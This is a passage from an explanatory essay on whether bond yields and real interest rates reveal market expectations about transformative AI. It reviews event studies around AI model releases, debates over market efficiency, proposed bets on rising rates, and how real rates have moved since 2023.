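None of these models explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were not really bad. On a separate Metaculus question about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the others. Their guess is reasonable, but it rests on only a few releases in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was already above 95% by autumn 2023.

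If faster AI progress lowers yields, low rates are no longer evidence that investors expect AI to take a long time. But the observed yield changes are responses to small pieces of news, and a firm expectation of 30% growth might affect yields quite differently.

### Open and closed models

Andrews and Farboodi studied releases of closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. His sample has 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

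Relative to trend, 30-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower 15 trading days after the release of a closed AI model than 15 days before it. After the release of an open model, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. Inflation-linked yields moved in the same directions, but by less. When Björkegren combined all the releases, the average effect was close to zero.

This makes it harder to attribute the falling yields to AI progress in general. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both. Björkegren suggests that open models might spread the gains more widely, or lead more companies to borrow and invest. He also allows that release dates might coincide by chance with other market news.

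In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend, though the gap between open and closed releases is more robust. He also divided the releases by performance, distance from the best available model, country of origin and change in the Metaculus forecast, but found the clearest difference between open and closed. Because he tried several divisions of a small sample, that difference is likely to be partly luck.

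A bigger problem for Andrews and Farboodi is that he found no meaningful difference between yield movements around releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and around those that pushed them back. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less statistically significant. Both studies found that yields fell around closed releases, but they reached different conclusions about whether faster progress was the reason.

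### Safer government debt

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, 2026) offers an explanation in which investors are optimistic. A Treasury bond is a claim on future taxes, so its value depends on how much the government will collect beyond what it spends. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by $43 billion.

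In the reverse calculation, they estimate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. Yields would fall by about 70 basis points, although the same article gives 101 elsewhere. With half a percentage point of extra growth, debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

Their calculation is consistent with the Ramsey rule. It assumes that in the long run the real rate rises one for one with growth, but finds that the improvement in public finances outweighs this. It also requires only small changes in expected growth. Kung and his co-authors cite a fall of 9 basis points in the ten-year yield around AI releases. At 70 basis points for every 0.1 percentage points of growth, this would mean that each release raised expected growth by little more than 0.01 percentage points, which is far easier to believe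 than the changes implied by the standard model.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against a US default and found no consistent movement. That counts against the fiscal explanation but doesn't rule it out, because its proponents expect the benefit to appear mostly as lower inflation and a lower term premium. They also acknowledge that Congress could give the extra revenue away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

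The fiscal effect is also limited, because better public finances can remove only the part of a yield that compensates investors for risk. The Ramsey effect has no such limit. Better public finances could therefore offset the effect on yields of a small increase in expected growth, but probably not that of a widespread belief in growth of 30% a year.

### Changes and levels

An event study measures how yields changed around certain dates, not what investors believed beforehand. Yields could fall by ten basis points whether investors had put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2050 at 1% or 30%. An event study therefore cannot show whether the low rates of 2022 reflected long timelines, inattention or some other cause.

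A fall in interest rates around model releases does not mean that AI lowers rates overall, since much of the news about AI arrives at other times and in other forms. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported that in May 2026, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007. Analysts attributed this partly to spending on AI infrastructure, along with fears of inflation and changing expectations of Federal Reserve policy. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push up interest rates whether or not anyone expects explosive growth, so high rates alone would not show that investors expect transformative AI.

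## Market efficiency, the proposed trades and the record since 2023

Even if the theory is right, low rates show only what investors believe. A forecaster has reason to adopt that belief only if investors are likely to know better than she does. To justify adopting it, Chow and colleagues relied on the efficient market hypothesis, which they did not try to defend in full.

### Reasons to trust the price

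"AGI and the EMH" argues that self-interested traders should correct obvious mistakes in prices. It also cites two cases in which prices seemed to contain information nobody had published. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors appear to have worked out which company was responsible before any definitive information was public. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian, then at the RAND think tank, noticed that shares in lithium producers had soared after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests (by 461%, according to the essay), while shares in producers of other candidate metals had not. He circulated a paper naming lithium as the bomb's material, and RAND's leaders suppressed it, apparently because he was right.

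In both cases somebody already knew the answer, and traders could collect their winnings fairly soon. But nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a bet on it made with 30-year bonds takes decades to resolve. Chow and colleagues listed testing how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work.

In one test, bond prices were poor predictors of real interest rates a few years ahead. In *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Sophia Cho and the bank's president, John Williams, checked whether the real rate that TIPS prices implied for the period five to ten years ahead predicted the Federal Reserve's inflation-adjusted policy rate three years later. They found essentially no predictive power, and the result was the same at four and five years. A statistical model of the economy did better, though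 it explained only 16% of the variation. Bond prices regained some predictive power when Cho and Williams used a model that strips out compensation for risk and illiquidity.

This evidence suggests that raw TIPS yields, which Chow and colleagues used, are a poor guide to what investors expect. It doesn't refute the essay, because it concerns the Fed's policy rate in three years rather than economic growth over thirty years.

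Another difficulty is the joint-hypothesis problem, which the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Nobody can call a price wrong without a theory of the right price, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong. Chow and colleagues mentioned this to explain why nobody can test market efficiency directly, and argued that the useful question is how quickly information spreads. But the problem also affects their conclusion, since investors might expect transformative AI fairly soon and not respond as the Ramsey rule predicts. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around AI releases, which makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

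### Had bond traders thought about AI?

A price combines the judgements of the people who trade, so it can't include a forecast that none of them has made. One commenter on the essay doubted that traders had considered the probability of transformative AI at all. Another, who reported trading interest rates for a large hedge fund, agreed, saying that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a huge increase in growth. The trader also thought that interest rates seldom reflect events more than a year or two away, even ones that everybody knows are coming.

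In a joint reply to their critics, Halperin and colleagues named two prominent investors who had certainly thought about AGI. Cathie Wood expected it within 6 to 12 years and believed it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. Halperin and colleagues added that everyone who tries to beat the market thinks they have noticed something others have missed, so the critics' objection would rule out ever betting that a wrong price will be corrected.

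However, Wood and Son are known for buying technology companies, and their views may not have influenced government bonds. The trader's testimony is more direct evidence about the bond market in early 2023, though it comes from only one person.

Inattention is a less convincing explanation now. In February 2026, Citrini published an essay that imagined AI destroying white-collar jobs and consumer demand by 2028. It spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time. In an interview for the Mercatus Center in March, Halperin said he didn't find the essay's economics convincing but took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. The timing could be a coincidence, but bond traders are unlikely to have missed the whole discussion.

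### A bet that pays off too late

A few well-informed traders can normally correct a price because they expect to profit when everyone else catches up. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argued that this incentive disappears with transformative AI. He imagined a machine that pays out $100 one day after such AI arrives. By then its owner is either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters, so on the last day nobody would pay anything for the machine. A buyer the day before would know she couldn't resell it, so she wouldn't pay for it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the present.

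A bet on rising rates could in principle pay off earlier, while money is still useful. But Jakob argued that this requires most savers to realise what is coming, and early enough for the investor to enjoy her winnings. He thought tens of millions of people would have to start saving less before rates moved. Interest rates would then roughly reflect the views of the upper middle class in America and Europe, not those of the best-informed investors.

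Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, made a similar point about extinction in the comments on the original essay. Traders who foresee an ordinary disaster get paid once it happens and everybody agrees that it has, but after extinction nobody would be left to agree. In his view, low rates showed only that traders did not expect most people to become convinced of imminent doom in the next few years.

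Caleb Maresca, who later built the models of saving ahead of AI, replied to Jakob that wealth might still bring prestige and political power after a boom, which would give traders a reason to act early. If savers were going to push rates up one day before transformative AI, some traders would bet on it two days before, others three days before, and so on. Jakob answered that the essay's argument depends on money losing most of its value, because otherwise the prospect of a boom wouldn't make people save less. He accepted that enormous profits could restore Maresca's reasoning, but thought such profits very implausible.

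Joel Becker, another commenter, found it strange to believe both that transformative AI was coming and that other people would fail to notice. An investor could even place her bet and then tell everyone why. Halperin and colleagues made the more general point that every bet against a price relies on the price eventually correcting.

That is true, but most such bets have a date when new information forces prices to adjust, such as the day a company reports its profits. Here, only visible change in the economy before the transformation is complete could do that. If growth accelerates over a decade, savers and traders will have plenty of time to react, and Jakob's objection is much weaker. If AI goes from modest economic effects to extinction within months, prices may never correct. Chow and colleagues accepted this, but said that anyone relying on it must believe both in a very sudden takeoff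 and in very inefficient markets. Jakob thought a less extreme assumption was enough, namely that transformative AI could be ten years away and the world might recognise it only one to three years beforehand. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a gradual transformation than against a sudden one.

### Too few believers

Carl Shulman, who has written about AI risk for many years, commented on Jakob's post to disagree about whether anyone could profit. He pointed out that people who foresaw AI progress had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. The investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon were buying AI shares, where they saw better returns than in betting on interest rates. But he thought such investors, some of whom managed tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, were too few to determine prices even in the semiconductor industry, which is far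 smaller than the bond market.

The authors' joint comment described government bond markets as among the most liquid and best-functioning ever to exist. This does little to answer Shulman's point. In a liquid market, an investor can sell a billion dollars of bonds without moving the price, because so many others are ready to buy. Some of those buyers are pension funds, which hold long-term bonds to cover payments due decades from now. One commenter suggested that it would be close to illegal for a fund to ignore its obligations after 2045 because its managers expected the world to end. Yudkowsky recalled that some traders foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and made fortunes, but didn't have enough money to move the wider market beforehand.

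The hedge-fund trader thought the Federal Reserve would also work against believers who bet on higher rates. If speculation about distant growth raised long-term rates, it would damage the economy, and the Fed would respond by cutting its own rate and, if necessary, buying bonds. This could delay a rise for years but is unlikely to prevent one indefinitely, because if people wanted to spend their savings, low rates would increase inflation and the Fed would have to raise them.

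### The Covid-19 precedent

Several commenters saw the start of the pandemic as proof that markets can be slow. Forum members were discussing the virus with alarm in late January 2020, but American share prices did not begin to crash until 20 February. Others defended the market, noting that the crash still came about three weeks before most of the public took the virus seriously, and that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases. One commenter had entered a forecasting tournament in mid-January in which only one entrant thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

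The joint comment doesn't address Covid, but a delay of a few weeks, if it was a delay, matters little to an argument about decades.

Yudkowsky drew a more troubling lesson from the same events, that someone who knew the date of transformative AI might still be wrong about interest rates. He doubted that anyone, even with advance knowledge of the pandemic, would have predicted a crash, then a late response from the Fed, an even steeper recovery and finally high inflation. Wei Dai, a well-known member of the forum's community, reported large profits from options that gained value when prices fell, but he only had to foresee that other people would soon be frightened.

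### Betting on higher rates

Chow and colleagues proposed two strategies for readers who were confident that the market was wrong. One was to short long-term government bonds, which means borrowing bonds, selling them, and buying them back more cheaply if their prices fall. They noted that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written that he was shorting 30-year government bonds.

"AGI and the EMH" estimated that $1 trillion was at stake in the US Treasury market alone. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury debt with an average duration of about four years, so a rise of one percentage point in yields would reduce its value by about 4%. A rise of three points, roughly what the essay's model gives for Ajeya Cotra's timelines, would reduce it by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of the debt's sensitivity to yields. If only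 their yields rose, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which the essay rounded down to $1 trillion.

This is the loss to bondholders, not the expected profit from betting against the bonds. A small investor could instead short LTPZ, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of about 20 years. By the same rule, a three-point rise would reduce the fund's value by 60%. The rule overstates the loss from a large rise, and a fall of about 45% is more realistic.

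The essay also mentions a fund that bets against long-term Treasuries with triple leverage, which would gain 162%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that this gain spread over ten years would be only about 10% a year, no better than ordinary shares had done. Another commenter replied that the gain could come within a year if rates moved quickly. The return therefore depends heavily on when other investors change their minds.

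Chow and colleagues acknowledged that the trade carried risks. Rates could fall before they rose, forcing the investor to close her position at a loss, or AI could kill everyone before the market corrected itself.

### Borrowing now

The other course is to borrow at today's rates and spend the money soon, which doesn't rely on the market ever correcting itself. In the essay's example of a 50% chance of extinction next year, borrowing is worthwhile at any rate below 100%. At a market rate of zero, the borrower would repay an average of $5 for every $10 borrowed. Chow and colleagues suggested that donors with short timelines could use such loans to fund AI safety research. They called this "impatient philanthropy", as a counterpart to Philip Trammell's argument that donors who care equally about all future generations should invest their money and give it away much later.

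Governments can borrow for thirty years at low rates, but commenters pointed out that hardly anyone will lend an individual money without security and wait 15 years for most of the repayment. Student loans and mortgages come closest, and Shulman reported that investors with short timelines liked cheap 30-year mortgages. Borrowers also risk being wrong about AGI arriving soon and having to repay the debt in a world that has carried on as usual. When a commenter asked whether donors should borrow to fund AI safety, Yudkowsky said not yet, and only if long-term loans were available and there was something useful to spend the money on.

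### What happened to real rates

Real rates have risen since the essay appeared. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It averaged 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). On 11 June 2026 it was 2.72%, according to Multpl's *30 year real interest rate* (2026), which uses Treasury data. The ordinary 30-year yield, which includes compensation for inflation, was 5.27% on 21 August, according to the St. Louis Fed.

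An investor who shorted bonds with a duration of 20 years at the end of 2022 would have gained roughly 20% from the change in real yields by June 2026, or a little over 5% a year. Her actual profit would have been smaller, because a short seller has to pay fees and pass on the bond's interest and inflation adjustments to whoever lent it to her, and the interest she earns on her cash may not cover this. Real yields rose, as the trade required, but the return was modest.

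The rise of about 1.1 points happens to match what the essay's model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, but that doesn't mean investors have come to believe in such a chance. In the Mercatus interview, Halperin said that monetary policy and the fight against inflation had probably caused the increase in long-term rates since the pandemic. He thought borrowing to build data centres was probably adding to it, and cited a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he believed was the largest a financially sound company had ever issued.

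Government deficits may also play a part, since the Treasury competes with companies for the same savings. Some of the rise may have little to do with expected rates. Liberty Street Economics reports that the real rate TIPS imply for five to ten years ahead rose by 1.5 points between late 2018 and early 2025, but that the typical increase was only half a point in models that try to remove compensation for risk and illiquidity. On that estimate, higher expected rates explain about a third of the rise, and faster growth could explain only part of that third. PIMCO suggests that AI may be holding real rates down for now, although it could raise growth in the long run.

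### Halperin's later position

Halperin still stands by the argument. In September 2025 he discussed how information spreads on Wall Street, and what secrecy about AI means for market efficiency, on the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*. By March 2026 he acknowledged that the 30-year real rate was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but said it was still within historical norms and far below what it would be if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco.

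He now states the claim more narrowly than the essay did. He told the Mercatus Center that growth of 10% a year or more would certainly raise rates a lot, but that growth of 5%, which would itself be astounding, would be hard to detect in rates. He said that investors did not foresee a growth explosion in the next five or ten years, and "maybe even the next 20 years", whereas the essay's horizon was 30 to 50 years. He considered rapid acceleration quite possible in the longer run. He also found it plausible that, in the near future, AI companies would keep growing very fast in an economy that resembled the late 1990s.

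This narrower claim is easier to reconcile with other signs of optimism. For instance, Wachter and Wachter estimate that investors expect growth of about 7% a year. That is consistent with a real rate of 2.7%, because in their model such growth raises the real rate by only about half a percentage point.

The success of AI companies is compatible with low rates too. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in a year, and that people in San Francisco were committing tens of billions of dollars and their careers to the belief that something like another industrial revolution was near. But one company can grow that fast without the world economy growing by 30% a year, and tens of billions of dollars is small compared with the $17 trillion of Treasury debt in the essay's estimate.
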